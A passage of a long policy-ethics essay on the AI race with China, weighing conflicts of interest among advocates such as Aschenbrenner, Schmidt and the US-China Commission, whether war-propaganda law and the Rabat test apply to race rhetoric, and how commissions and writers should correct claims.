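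The boom and the crash are both weak evidence about whether Aschenbrenner was right to call for a race. The boom showed that chips and power companies had been good investments for a while. Stanciuc (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value*, attributes the crash to heavy borrowing and too little diversification rather than to Aschenbrenner's view of AI. He also could not have known about the $45 billion when he wrote the essay. In June 2024 he had only the hope of large profits, and he was frank about it, telling Patel that if markets came to expect AGI the next day, an investor could "maybe make 100x".

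### Did he profit from the race, or only from AI?

That remark shows how his writing and his investments could help each other. A fund that buys early makes money when everyone else changes their mind, and he was trying to change their minds. The essay also made him famous among the kind of people who invest in hedge funds.

He had less to gain from the part about China. His fund would do well if companies spent heavily on chips and electricity, which they might do just to sell chatbots. A government convinced it was in a race would probably spend more, and faster, so his call for a huge build-out suited his investments. His call for a government-led project suited them less well. He told Patel that the fund would have to get its timing right on nationalisation, which could be very bad for an AI company's shareholders. Now that he has a large stake in Anthropic, he would lose even more if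 the labs merged into a state project on poor terms.

Opinions of Aschenbrenner's motives differ. In Goldman's profile, a former OpenAI governance researcher says some people who worry about AI killing everyone think he "sold out". Sholto Douglas, a friend and former roommate who works at Anthropic, calls the fund a "theory of change", a way to gain a credible voice in finance by betting on his own forecast. Aschenbrenner similarly told Patel that most people who understood AI worked in labs and couldn't speak freely, whereas the fund would make him independent and put him in a position to advise important people.

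Another former colleague told Goldman that he either no longer thought the danger to humanity was a big deal or was arguably being disingenuous. A third possibility is that he thought the danger was serious but manageable. In the essay, he called control of superintelligence an unsolved but solvable problem and warned that failure could easily be catastrophic. A reader replying to *jeffreycaruso's Shortform* (jeffreycaruso, 2024) explained the fund similarly, as the work of someone who thinks making AI safe is only slightly harder than making it more capable.

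*chanamessinger's Shortform*, an early criticism from within the effective altruism movement, expressed nervousness about the hedge fund but said that most of his impact would come through his influence on governments. That seems right. Any harm the fund did probably came less from moving share prices than from giving someone who advised governments a reason to be overconfident.

### Other people's money

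While Eric Schmidt chaired the AI commission that reported in 2021, he and entities connected to him made more than 50 investments in AI companies, according to an October 2022 CNBC story. The commission recommended $40 billion for AI research. CNBC found no sign that he had broken any rules, and the commission included other technology executives by design. But readers of the report had no public list of his investments to consult.

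Scale AI and Palantir sold AI to the Pentagon while they were urging it to spend more. Transformer reports that Scale won a $249 million deal in 2022 and that Palantir won up to $10 billion in contracts. Alexandr Wang's "AI War" advertisement can't have helped Scale win its deal, because it appeared more than two years later, but Wang had good reason to want more such deals.

When Jacob Helberg, a member of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, he was advising Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp. Brown, an editor at The Information, also identifies him as the husband of the venture capitalist Keith Rabois. Palantir sells AI to armed forces and might well have gained from the crash programme that the Commission proposed. No public evidence shows that Palantir asked Helberg to promote the programme, or that he would have spoken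 differently without the job.

More recently, money has gone into advertising and elections. Meta funds the American Edge Project, which ran Facebook and television advertisements in 2025 about the AI race with China. The project's head, Doug Kelly, has argued that a patchwork of state AI laws would help China surge ahead. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). It raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour the AI industry and to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

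These companies disagree about export controls. Nvidia opposes them and makes money by selling chips to China. A trade group that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has also resisted tighter controls. Anthropic favours controls and would face stronger competition if Chinese labs had better chips. Nvidia and Anthropic can't both be right about which policy would help America win, and we can't tell which of them is right from their financial interests.

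Some critics of the race also have funders with a stake in AI policy. Transformer, which published a history of the AI race, discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The foundation also funds the centre where the history's writer is a resident journalist. Under its old name, Open Philanthropy, it gave OpenAI $30 million, and its former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025. The foundation also funded RAND and the Georgetown think tank whose former staff helped to design the chip controls. It has therefore paid for criticism of the race and for some of the institutions that the critics hold partly responsible for it. Anyone who dismisses Aschenbrenner's essay because of his fund should, to be consistent, also dismiss Transformer's article, so it would be better to check the claims in both.

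### What a conflict of interest is

The political theorist Dennis Thompson gave a widely used definition of conflict of interest in a 1993 article about medicine. A professional has a primary interest, such as a patient's health or the truth of a research result, and may have a secondary one, such as money. A conflict of interest is a set of conditions in which the secondary interest tends to have too much influence on the professional's judgment about the primary one. The conflict exists even if the professional judges well, so a doctor who owns shares in a drug company has one before prescribing anything.

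Thompson thought a conflict of interest is worse when the gain is large, the person has a lot of discretion, a bad judgment would do great harm, and the person is hard to hold to account. All four conditions apply to predictions about superintelligence. The sums are enormous, the evidence leaves a lot of room for judgment, mistakes would do great harm, and accountability is difficult because it may take years to find out who was right.

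The philosopher Michael Davis adds the condition that a person has a conflict of interest only if someone else is relying on them to exercise judgment on that person's behalf. Schmidt and Helberg clearly met this condition, because Congress had set up their commissions to advise it. Aschenbrenner's case is less obvious. He owed this kind of judgment to his fund's investors, but nobody had appointed him to advise the country. Still, he wanted officials to rely on his judgment, so it would be odd to excuse him because they hadn't asked for it.

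Davis compares a person with a conflict of interest to a faulty gauge. The gauge may give the right reading, but nobody should rely on it without checking.

### A motive isn't a refutation

Aschenbrenner's figures for the growth in computing power would be just as accurate or inaccurate if he had no financial interest in them. We should judge them by the evidence on computing power, not by his finances.

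A financial interest matters more when people have to take the speaker's word. As an invented example, suppose an independent expert would say "China is racing" 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. A listener who starts at 50% should move to 80% after hearing the expert. Now suppose a contractor who sells to the Pentagon would say it 90% of the time if it were true and 60% if it were false. The same listener should move only to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. But if the contractor produces a document that anyone can check, it is as strong as evidence as it would be if the expert had produced it.

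The financial interest may also result from the belief. People who sincerely expect AGI soon will often buy shares in companies that would profit from it, just as a doctor who believes in a new drug may invest in it. One way to tell whether the belief came first is to look at what someone thought before there was money in it. Aschenbrenner told Patel that he had held similar views a year earlier, though we have only his word for this. He has also risked a lot on those views. His spokesperson told Goldman that almost all his net worth was in the fund, and the fund bought in January 2025 when other investors were selling out of fear over DeepSeek's R1 model.

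His investments are fairly good evidence that he believed AI would advance quickly, but much weaker evidence that he was sure China was racing to AGI, because they could have paid off even if it wasn't.

A sincere believer can still be at fault, as Clifford's shipowner was for talking himself into believing his ship was safe. A financial interest makes such self-deception easier, because people look less hard for evidence against a belief they profit from, usually without noticing. Trying to be honest isn't enough to correct this, so the duty to check grows with the interest. The natural way to carry out that duty is to ask knowledgeable people to look for mistakes, choosing ones who have nothing to gain.

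By his own account, Aschenbrenner most needed that help on China. When Patel asked which perspectives he was missing, he agreed that China was an important one. He said he was "really uncertain" how seriously China was taking AGI. He also repeated a second-hand story that Beijing was keeping its senior AI researchers from travelling, and admitted that he didn't know whether it was true. In the essay's introduction he thanks nine people by name for formative discussions. They are mostly AI researchers, and one of them, Carl Shulman, became the fund's director of research. None is known mainly as a China specialist. He also thanks many unnamed people, so he may have consulted a specialist. But someone who was about to raise money on the strength of the essay, and who knew that he didn't understand China well, should have made sure to consult one.

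### Does disclosure help?

The other obvious duty is to disclose the interest. Disclosure takes little effort and lets readers allow for possible bias, but it can also make advice worse.

Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore showed this in an experiment published in 2005. Some students, the estimators, had to guess how much money was in several jars of coins, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. They earned more for guessing accurately. Other students, the advisers, could examine the jars closely and sent the estimators suggestions. The researchers paid one group of advisers for helping their estimators guess accurately. They paid two other groups more if the estimators guessed too high, and they told the estimators about this incentive in only one of those groups.

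Advisers with no conflict of interest suggested about $16 on average, those with an undisclosed conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough. They guessed about $18, compared with about $17 among those who didn't know, and they earned less money.

Cain and his colleagues suggested two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount their advice, or they may feel that misleading a listener is acceptable once they have given a warning. An advocate could easily reason in the second way, thinking that after mentioning the fund on an "About" page, any reader who gets carried away has only themselves to blame.

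The experiment is a limited guide to the AI race because the advisers were students playing for small sums, with no reputation to protect. Aschenbrenner would look foolish if his forecasts failed badly, and rivals could criticise him in public, as many did. In later, more encouraging work, Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found that when advisers could choose whether to have a conflict of interest, those who would have to disclose it were more likely to avoid it.

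Advocates should therefore at least disclose a conflict of interest, and preferably avoid it if they can. Aschenbrenner could have published the essay and waited a year before raising money. Schmidt could have stopped investing in AI companies while he chaired the commission. Either step would have cost them something, but far less than they were asking their country to spend.

### Three kinds of advocate

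A financial interest gives an advocate more ways to go wrong, such as checking claims carelessly or hiding the interest, but it does not seem to add blame by itself. Two writers might publish the same call for a race on the same evidence, though only one of them owns an AI fund. If both have checked their claims equally well, and the owner has told readers about the fund, it is hard to see why the owner deserves more blame.

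Aschenbrenner was mostly a sincere advocate who disclosed his interest. He announced his firm in a public interview, and named it and his backers within weeks at most. His introduction mentioned his old job but not the firm, which is a small fault. It was worse to leave a gap he knew about in his understanding of China while he had a financial stake in his thesis. He deserves somewhat more blame for that than a writer with the same gap and no fund.

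Wang's interest was visible too, since he signed his letter as the head of a company that sold AI to the government. Readers expect an advertisement to serve whoever paid for it, but they might not have realised how closely his requests for spending on computing and data matched his business.

Schmidt seems to have been sincere as well, but the people relying on his report couldn't easily see what he owned. That is a more serious failing, even if every recommendation was sound. According to Davis, someone who keeps quiet about a conflict lets others think their judgment is more reliable than it is. Most readers knew that Schmidt had run Google, so they had some reason to be wary, but having once run a company is different from investing in dozens of them while giving official advice. The American Edge Project raises a similar worry, because a person who sees one of its television advertisements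 may not know that Meta pays for it.

Insincere advocates are the most blameworthy, because money is their reason for making the claim and not just a source of bias. No advocate has been proved insincere. The closest case is Sam Altman's reported claim in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", if the official who called it a sales pitch was right. Disclosing his financial interest would have made no difference, because the officials already knew that he wanted money from them.

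## Do the legal bans on war propaganda offer a standard for judging race rhetoric?

Most countries have joined a treaty that requires them to ban propaganda for war, and courts have punished several people, one of them with death, for what they published or broadcast. The ban doesn't cover calls for an AI race, because urging a country to build something is not urging it to attack anyone. Nor is it generally a crime to exaggerate China's interest in AGI, even for money. The law can still help with moral judgment, since lawyers have thought hard about when speakers should be held responsible for what their audiences do.

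### What the law bans

The United Nations took up war propaganda in 1947, when the Soviet Union proposed a resolution accusing particular countries of it, including the United States. Delegates preferred a milder text from Australia, Canada and France, which became Resolution 110 (II), the UN General Assembly's *Measures to be taken against propaganda* (1947). The resolution condemned propaganda "either designed or likely to provoke or encourage" a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Both superpowers voted for it in committee. It was easy to support because it only asked governments to take suitable steps within their constitutional limits, such as publicising friendly relations between nations.

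The binding rule is Article 20(1) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty that the UN General Assembly adopted in 1966. It reads in full: "Any propaganda for war shall be prohibited by law." Aswad (2023) points out in *Propaganda for War & International Human Rights Standards* that the treaty defines neither "propaganda" nor "war". Delegates argued about the article from 1947 to 1961. They rejected several proposals to ban only incitement to war and approved the present wording by 53 votes to 21, with the United States and much of Western Europe voting against it.

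The UN Human Rights Committee, a group of independent experts who monitor the covenant, later narrowed the ban in *General Comment 11* (1983) to propaganda "threatening or resulting in" aggression or a breach of the peace contrary to the UN Charter. People may still advocate their country's right to defend itself. The Committee's interpretations are influential but not legally binding.

Scholars mostly agree that "war" here means aggression, but they disagree about how much "propaganda" covers. The most thorough study is Michael Kearney's *The Prohibition of Propaganda for War in International Law* (2007). According to Aswad, Kearney thinks the ban may cover more than incitement, partly because the delegates rejected that narrower word. The UN's expert on freedom of expression thinks the ban covers only incitement, and only before a war begins.

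Aswad would limit the ban to intentionally spreading information that is likely to lead to imminent war. Aswad bases this limit on Article 19 of the same covenant, which protects free expression and requires a government that restricts speech to define the restriction clearly, have a legitimate aim and choose the least restrictive means that will work. A general law against promoting war would be too vague, and would punish people whose words were unlikely to lead to war.

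Seventeen of the covenant's 173 member states have qualified their acceptance of Article 20(1). France and Thailand, for example, said that "war" meant only wars that break international law. The United States joined in 1992 with a reservation that the article does not require it to restrict speech that its Constitution protects. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it. So neither the United States nor China has fully accepted the duty to ban war propaganda.

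### How courts have treated propagandists

In 1945 and 1946, the main Nuremberg tribunal tried two men for their work as Nazi propagandists. Julius Streicher edited the antisemitic newspaper Der Stürmer, and Hans Fritzsche ran the Propaganda Ministry's radio division and presented his own programme.

The judges convicted Streicher of crimes against humanity, and he was hanged. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Assessing Guilt*, the judges relied on 23 articles calling for the extermination of the Jews. They also needed to show that Streicher knew about the killings, and their main evidence was his subscription to a Swiss Jewish newspaper that had reported them.

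The Nuremberg judges acquitted Hans Fritzsche on all three counts against him. They accepted that he had made strong propagandist statements, but thought he was trying to win support for Hitler and the war effort, not to incite atrocities. They also thought his job was too junior for them to conclude that he had planned the propaganda campaigns. The Soviet judge dissented, arguing that the Nazis had needed lies as much as weapons.

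A later American tribunal at Nuremberg convicted Otto Dietrich, Hitler's press chief, of crimes against humanity. Dietrich had controlled what German newspapers printed by issuing daily instructions. Gordon, in *The Forgotten Nuremberg Hate Speech Case*, stresses that he was convicted even though the language at issue did not directly call for violence. The judges found that he had set out to enrage Germans against the Jews and to quiet any doubts about persecuting them.

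Streicher, Fritzsche and Dietrich, who all spread propaganda for Hitler, also faced charges of plotting or preparing aggressive war, but the judges convicted none of them on those charges. They found that Streicher had not been closely involved in making the policies that led to war. The judges punished Streicher and Dietrich for helping to make mass murder acceptable, and nothing in the campaign for an AI race is comparable to that.

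The Rwandan cases concern a different crime, "direct and public incitement to commit genocide." UNHCR's *Special considerations for hate speech* explains that this is a crime in itself under the Genocide Convention and the statute of the International Criminal Court. A speaker can be guilty of it even if nobody acts on the words.

In 2003, a UN tribunal set up after the 1994 Rwandan genocide convicted three men who worked in the media of genocide, incitement to genocide and other crimes. Ferdinand Nahimana and Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza had founded the radio station RTLM, and Hassan Ngeze had edited the newspaper Kangura. The Open Society Justice Initiative, a legal organisation that intervened in the appeal, thought the trial judges had blurred the line between hate speech and international crimes (Justice Initiative's *The Prosecutor v. Nahimana et al*).

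The appeal judges reversed much of this in 2007. According to the ICTR's *Summary of Judgement, Nahimana et al. v. The Prosecutor* (2007), they threw out the findings that relied on issues of Kangura from before 1994, since the tribunal could punish only crimes committed in that year. They also held that RTLM had stirred up ethnic hatred in the first months of 1994, but that prosecutors had not proved it directly called for genocide before the killing began in April. The judges reduced the three men's sentences to 30, 32 and 35 years, according to the International Crimes Database's *Ferdinand Nahimana, Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, Hassan Ngeze v. The Prosecutor*.

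The appeal judges distinguished between preparing an audience for a crime and telling it to commit one. No international court can yet make the same distinction for aggressive war, because inciting aggression isn't a separate crime in the International Criminal Court's statute. Kearney's book proposes making it one.

### Why race rhetoric falls outside the ban

The General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression covers armed force by one state against another, such as invasions, attacks and blockades. Race advocates asked for data centres, research money, better security at the labs and limits on exports. Refusing to sell chips to China is not aggression under this definition, even though it may hurt China as much as a blockade would.

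Aschenbrenner came closer to the subject of war when he wrote that a large lead might let a country destroy its rival's nuclear weapons. But he presented this as a reason not to fall behind, and he wanted America to offer China terms once America was ahead. Schmidt and Wang came closer still in *Superintelligence Strategy*, where they and Hendrycks warned against a race and described how states could deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, including attacks on data centres. But they too were proposing deterrence rather than calling for war.

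Advocates also say that racing is a form of defence. They don't need the exemption for self-defence, because building AI is not a use of force. If it were, the exemption would not cover it, because the UN Charter allows force in self-defence only if an armed attack occurs, and nobody claims that China has made one. Calling something defensive also proves very little. Vladimir Putin cited the Charter's article on self-defence on the day Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

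Critics who want to stretch the law to cover race rhetoric have a better case under the 1947 resolution, which covers speech that is merely likely to encourage a "threat to the peace". According to Aswad, the Security Council has applied this term to the spread of weapons of mass destruction and to an outbreak of disease. If Katzke and Futerman are right that a race to superintelligence could lead to war, calling for such a race might fit the resolution's wording. But so might calling for more nuclear missiles, or for almost any large military programme. Even if the argument succeeded, the resolution would only condemn the speech, since it creates no offence.

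The words "designed or likely" are still useful for moral judgment. They cover people who want conflict, and also people who want peace but foreseeably make conflict more likely. Most race advocates, if the words cover them at all, belong in the second group.

### Borrowing a test from hate-speech law

A more detailed test exists for the second part of Article 20, which requires states to ban advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. In October 2012, experts meeting in Rabat, Morocco, agreed on six factors for deciding when such speech is serious enough to be a crime. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) published them in the *Rabat Plan of Action* (2012).

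The experts also distinguished between criminal speech, speech that might justify a lawsuit or an administrative penalty, and speech that deserves no penalty but still raises concerns about tolerance, civility and other people's rights. If race rhetoric fits any of these categories, it fits the last, which people may criticise but governments shouldn't punish.

Neither the Commission nor Aschenbrenner based the case for racing on hatred of Chinese people, so their texts are very different from the kind of speech the experts had in mind. But the factors are also a reasonable guide to how much harm any speech might do.

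| Factor | The Commission's recommendation | "Situational Awareness" |
|---|---|---|
| Context: the political situation at the time | Tension over chips and Taiwan, but an agreement on nuclear weapons three days earlier | The same tension, but official talks on AI the month before |
| Speaker: standing with the audience | Official adviser to Congress | Former OpenAI researcher with no public office |
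| Intent: what the speaker wanted | An American race to AGI; no sign of wanting war | A long American lead, then a deal with China |
| Content and form: how direct, provocative and balanced | Very direct, dry, with no alternatives | Direct and dramatic, with warnings and conditions |
| Extent: reach, and whether the audience could act | Went straight to Congress, which could fund it | Spread widely among investors and officials |
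| Likelihood: how probable and how soon the harm was | Low; Congress never created the programme | Low, and very hard to estimate |

The Commission does worse on speaker and content, but Aschenbrenner does worse on provocation, because an essay about dictators with superintelligence is much more frightening than a paragraph about contracts. Which of them does worse on extent depends on whether the number of readers matters more than who they are. The experts consider both, and ask specifically whether the audience had the means to act, and Congress had the means to fund a race.

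The rule on intent is too lenient for moral purposes. OHCHR's *One-pager on "incitement to hatred"* (2022) says that negligence and recklessness are not enough for an offence, and that a statement must meet all six parts of the test. That is sensible when a conviction could mean prison. But we often blame people for carelessness, which is the main complaint against the Commission. Careless advocates can therefore deserve blame, though intent should affect how much they deserve.

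The likelihood criterion also needs adjusting. Under the Rabat test, a court must find a reasonable probability that the speech would succeed in inciting action, and the causal link must be fairly direct. Rhetoric promoting an AI race would cause harm less directly. Suppose the harm depends on four steps: Congress funds a programme, Beijing responds with its own, both sides cut back on safety, and something goes badly wrong. If each step has a 50% chance of following the one before, the chance of all four is about 6%. A court would probably consider that too remote, but someone giving advice shouldn't ignore a 6% chance of a catastrophe.

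The test's biggest gap for judging AI race rhetoric is that none of its six factors concerns whether the speaker was right. A test for incitement to hatred can reasonably leave this out, since no evidence could justify urging violence against an ethnic group. But whether racing China in AI is good advice depends heavily on what China is doing and how dangerous racing would be.

Einstein and Szilard's letter to Roosevelt would score highly on context, speaker and extent, yet they had good reason to write it. A high score on these factors therefore shows that a speaker has a lot of influence and should use it carefully, but not that they have done anything wrong.

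### What happens when governments enforce such rules

The history of Article 20(1) gives a reason not to turn a standard for race rhetoric into law. During the negotiations, Soviet delegates complained that the Western press promoted war and served the arms industry. Their complaint resembles the modern charge that AI companies talk about China to win contracts. The Soviet complaint may sometimes have been fair, but it came from a government that allowed no free press, and Western delegates feared that such governments would use a ban to silence people.

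Western countries could use the idea too. The UN General Assembly's *Condemnation of propaganda against peace* (1950) extended "propaganda" to include stopping the press and radio from reporting international events. This described Soviet censorship well, though it isn't what most people mean by propaganda.

More recent experience is little better. In 2019 Russia told the Human Rights Committee about its law against calls for aggressive war. Three years later it invaded Ukraine and began jailing Russians who criticised the invasion. Aswad notes that when the Committee reviewed Russia's record in 2022, it didn't mention the government's war propaganda. The Rabat experts had likewise found that governments often fail to prosecute real incitement to hatred, and use vague laws against it to persecute minorities.

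Democracies can also be careless in applying the ban on war propaganda. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the European Union banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik. RT France sued, and the EU's General Court upheld the ban in July 2022, partly by citing Article 20(1). The court applied the article to repeated statements supporting a war already under way, without considering the covenant's protection for free expression. Several EU members had earlier entered reservations to Article 20(1) because they saw it as a danger to free speech.

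A law against race rhetoric would be at least as easy to misuse as a ban on war propaganda. The American government called its own AI plan "Winning the Race", so it would be unlikely to prosecute OpenAI for saying the same thing. It might instead accuse Americans who want talks with Beijing of spreading Chinese propaganda. China's foreign ministry, which called Amodei's warning "fearmongering", could use a similar law against anyone in China who warned about American AI.

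Aswad argues that the ban on war propaganda applies to states as well as private speakers, and that governments should stop producing propaganda and speak out against it before they censor anyone else. The same order makes sense for rhetoric about an AI race. Officials who think the rhetoric has gone too far can stop using it without passing any law.

American courts would strike down a ban on calls for an AI race. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had spoken at a rally of possible "revengeance" against the government. It held that the government may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speaker is trying to bring about imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A call for an AI race does not meet this test, because Congress would break no law by funding an AGI programme and would take months or years to do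 so.

There is a good reason to require imminence even when the possible harm is large but slow. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1927 that if there is time to answer a bad argument, the remedy is more speech, not enforced silence. Lovely answered the Commission within a day, and critics have had more than two years to answer Aschenbrenner. The delay before any harm doesn't make the original advice better, but it gives other people time to correct it.

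Brandenburg protects advocates from the government, not from criticism. The Klan leader had a right to make his speech, but it was still vile. An advocate therefore can't answer a moral charge by citing free speech, which also protects the critics.

Harsh criticism can discourage speech too. An analyst who expects to be called a warmonger may keep quiet about a Chinese programme that is dangerous. That would be a serious loss, especially as some warnings about China, such as those about its labs' hacking capabilities, have looked more justified with time. So it is better not to call race rhetoric "war propaganda". The term suggests that the advocates wanted an attack on China, and critics who use it without evidence make the kind of careless accusation they object to in others.

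## How does responsibility differ between a commission, a think tank and a single writer, and what does each owe now?

Critics who want to be careful also have to work out whom to accuse. This is easy with Aschenbrenner, who wrote his essay alone. It is harder with the Commission's call for a race to AGI, because twelve commissioners voted for it, a professional staff supported them, and one commissioner, Michael Kuiken, says he proposed it.

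### Can a commission be to blame?

If a swimmer drowns, we might blame a lifeboat crew as a group, but not a crowd of strangers on the beach. In "Group Agency" (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can deserve blame in its own right if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options on the evidence, and has enough control to act on its judgment. The crew has a procedure for forming a judgment, which the crowd lacks.

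A group's judgment can also differ from what most of its members think. Suppose three commissioners agree to recommend a crash programme only if China may be about to surprise America and a programme would make America safer.

| Commissioner | China may surprise America? | A programme would make America safer? | Recommend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
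| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If they vote on each reason and follow the result, they will recommend a programme that two of the three oppose. Both opponents can truthfully say they were against it, so blaming only individuals would miss much of what went wrong.

Pettit gives the example of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the manslaughter prosecutions failed. Pettit thinks that if we can't hold such a company responsible, a badly run organisation can do terrible harm without anyone fully answering for it.

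The Commission meets List and Pettit's conditions. It gathers evidence, votes by its own rules and can change its position. It controlled its recommendations, though not what Congress did with them.

The Commission's members can still be responsible for how they ran it and what they went along with, even if the Commission itself is to blame. Kuiken probably has the largest share of that responsibility. He told Axios (2025) that he "put this idea on the table", and that the Commission had more or less left the executive branch to work out how to do it.

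The letter from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission says the other eleven commissioners agreed on the report's key recommendations, and the AGI programme heads that list. So they can't easily defend themselves by saying they voted for the report as a whole. A commissioner with doubts could have asked to move the programme down the list, or attached a separate statement, as commissioners did in some earlier years. Anyone who had serious doubts and kept quiet is arguably more to blame than someone Kuiken had convinced.

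The Commission's staff helped produce the report but had no vote. They would be at fault if they knew how thin the evidence was and didn't tell the commissioners, but nothing shows that this happened.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission can also point out that the law requires it to advise Congress, but Congress never required it to propose a race to AGI. The Commission describes its mandate as to monitor, investigate and report, and to make recommendations "where appropriate".

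Schmidt's commission, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), has a better version of this defence. According to the executive director's letter in its *Final Report*, Congress gave it the mission of maintaining America's advantage in AI, so its members had to work out how America could stay ahead, not whether it should try. They could still have told Congress how dangerous staying ahead might become. Government departments also lent the commission civilian and military staff, so the government was partly advising itself.

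### Think tanks and insiders

People listen to a think tank because it claims to employ experts, but an expert on missiles isn't automatically an expert on Chinese AI policy. A think tank's main duties are therefore to make sure that its writers know their subject and that somebody competent checks their work.

Whether a think tank deserves blame as a group depends on who decides the positions its staff take. The Heritage Foundation has a "one voice" policy, under which its staff are supposed to take the same position in public, so Heritage itself would be responsible if it called for a race. Brookings lets its scholars reach their own conclusions, so Kyle Chan's view that China's leaders are not "AGI-pilled" is his own. Brookings would be at fault for a scholar's reckless claim about China mainly if it had hired or reviewed carelessly.

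Aschenbrenner held no public office and had no institution behind him. His authority came from having worked at OpenAI, which was a good reason to trust him about progress in American labs but not about Beijing's plans. Readers don't always distinguish between the two subjects, so a writer who relies on inside knowledge should say where that knowledge ends. Aschenbrenner partly did this when he admitted he didn't know what the CCP intended.

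A single writer can't share the blame with colleagues, but also has fewer ways to find things out. The Commission could call witnesses, question intelligence officials and have its staff study Chinese sources. If the Commission and Aschenbrenner made the same claim on the same weak evidence, the Commission would be more at fault.

Aschenbrenner can correct his mistakes much faster than the Commission can, though. He could add a note to his website in an afternoon, whereas the Commission needs its members to agree and normally makes recommendations once a year. Its 2024 report was current only to 11 October, more than five weeks before it came out.

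### What makes a good correction?

Even advocates who had good evidence when they spoke should tell people if the evidence no longer supports what they said. Correcting a claim is hard because people go on using information after learning that it is wrong.

In 1994 the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain details such as the thick smoke. They did this less when they also read about another possible cause, such as arson.

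Simply saying that China isn't racing to AGI may therefore have little effect. Advocates should also explain what China seems to be doing instead, and publish the correction as prominently as the original claim, where the same readers will see it.

Advocates who haven't changed their minds should say what would change them. They should also support measures that make a race less dangerous, such as better security at the labs, a hotline for AI incidents and ways to verify limits on training. Most of these make sense whether or not China is racing, so advocates can support them without admitting a mistake.

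### Has the Commission dropped the idea?

The Commission's next annual report, in November 2025, made a different top recommendation, which was to create a single body to run export controls and sanctions. The commissioners again approved the report unanimously, according to LatestLY. None of the public recommendations in USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission’s 2025 Recommendations* (2025) repeats the call for an AGI programme. The nearest ones concern robots, quantum computers and renting advanced chips to China through the cloud instead of selling them.

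The list includes no explanation of why the AGI programme is missing. In the same document, the Commission refers to its 2017 and 2023 advice on foreign investment, so it does follow up on old recommendations when it chooses to. It also put one recommendation, on competition with China over advanced technology, in a classified annex. That recommendation could be about AGI, but it could equally be about chips or something else.

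The Commission was more open about its assumptions in 2025. When it asked for a national goal called "Quantum First", it wrote that it "presumes that China is actively racing" to build quantum computers that can break codes, and that China is probably hiding its best work. Kuiken had made a similar assumption about AI in 2024, but the AGI recommendation didn't mention it. This time members of Congress could see that this was a presumption, not a finding. It would be hard to disprove, however, because if China were hiding a programme, one would expect to find no sign of it. The Commission should also have said what would make it drop the presumption.

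The staff paper "Two Loops", which the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published in March 2026, comes closer to a correction. In it, Ngor Luong distinguishes AGI from China's "general AI", which is aimed more at goals like factory productivity than at rivalling human minds. Luong says China is betting on widespread use rather than a single breakthrough model, and warns that American policy "could be targeting the wrong layer of the competition".

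This gives readers another explanation of what China is doing, as a good correction should. Luong cites a July 2022 Georgetown University study for the meaning of the Chinese term, so the Commission could have made the same distinction before it asked for a race to AGI. But a staff paper doesn't commit the commissioners to its views, and the distinction appears in a box of definitions, which is much less prominent than the top of an annual report.

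The Commission has since repeated part of the argument in its own name. In a press release about a glossary of AI terms, it says the two countries are "pursuing fundamentally different theories" of how to win leadership in AI. If so, the 2024 proposal needed a better explanation of why America should treat China as a rival in a race to AGI.

The 2026 annual report has 30 recommendations, and Radio Free Asia's summary doesn't mention an AGI programme. A short news summary could leave out a recommendation, though it would be surprising to omit a new Manhattan Project. The Commission also reports that China's shortage of computing power is "substantial", largely because of export controls (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US commission says China’s military is seeking Nvidia’s most advanced chips*). That doesn't fit well with Kuiken's earlier advice to assume that China might be further ahead than anyone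 thought, although better algorithms could make up for some of the shortage.

The Commission seems to have let its AGI proposal lapse without withdrawing it. It owes Congress a plain statement of whether it still supports the programme and why. Randall Schriver and Kuiken, who defended the idea to Axios, are now the Commission's chair and vice chair, so they are well placed to make that statement. The AI chapter of the 2026 report is labelled "Part One", and the second part would be a good place for the statement.

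### Schmidt and Wang against a Manhattan Project

Less than two months after Alexandr Wang's "AI War" advertisement, he and Eric Schmidt publicly opposed the Commission's proposal. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence would be more likely to provoke China than to make America safe.

They imagine a desert compound full of chips and top researchers, many of them Chinese nationals. Satellites could easily spot it, and an enemy could attack it. China would have no reason to wait quietly until America gained the power to dictate terms or lost control of its AI. It would probably respond with hostile measures of its own.

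This is partly a caricature. The Commission asked for contracts with companies and priority for equipment, not a desert compound, and it never said it wanted a monopoly on power. But the main objection still holds, because China could also see companies' large data centres, and the Commission had openly called the programme a race.

Hendrycks and colleagues' alternative is deterrence through threats of sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They think the threat already exists and want to make the deterrence more stable. Countries would build data centres away from cities, be more open about what happens inside them and tell each other in advance how they might escalate. America would also keep dangerous AI from terrorists and make more of its own chips and drones.

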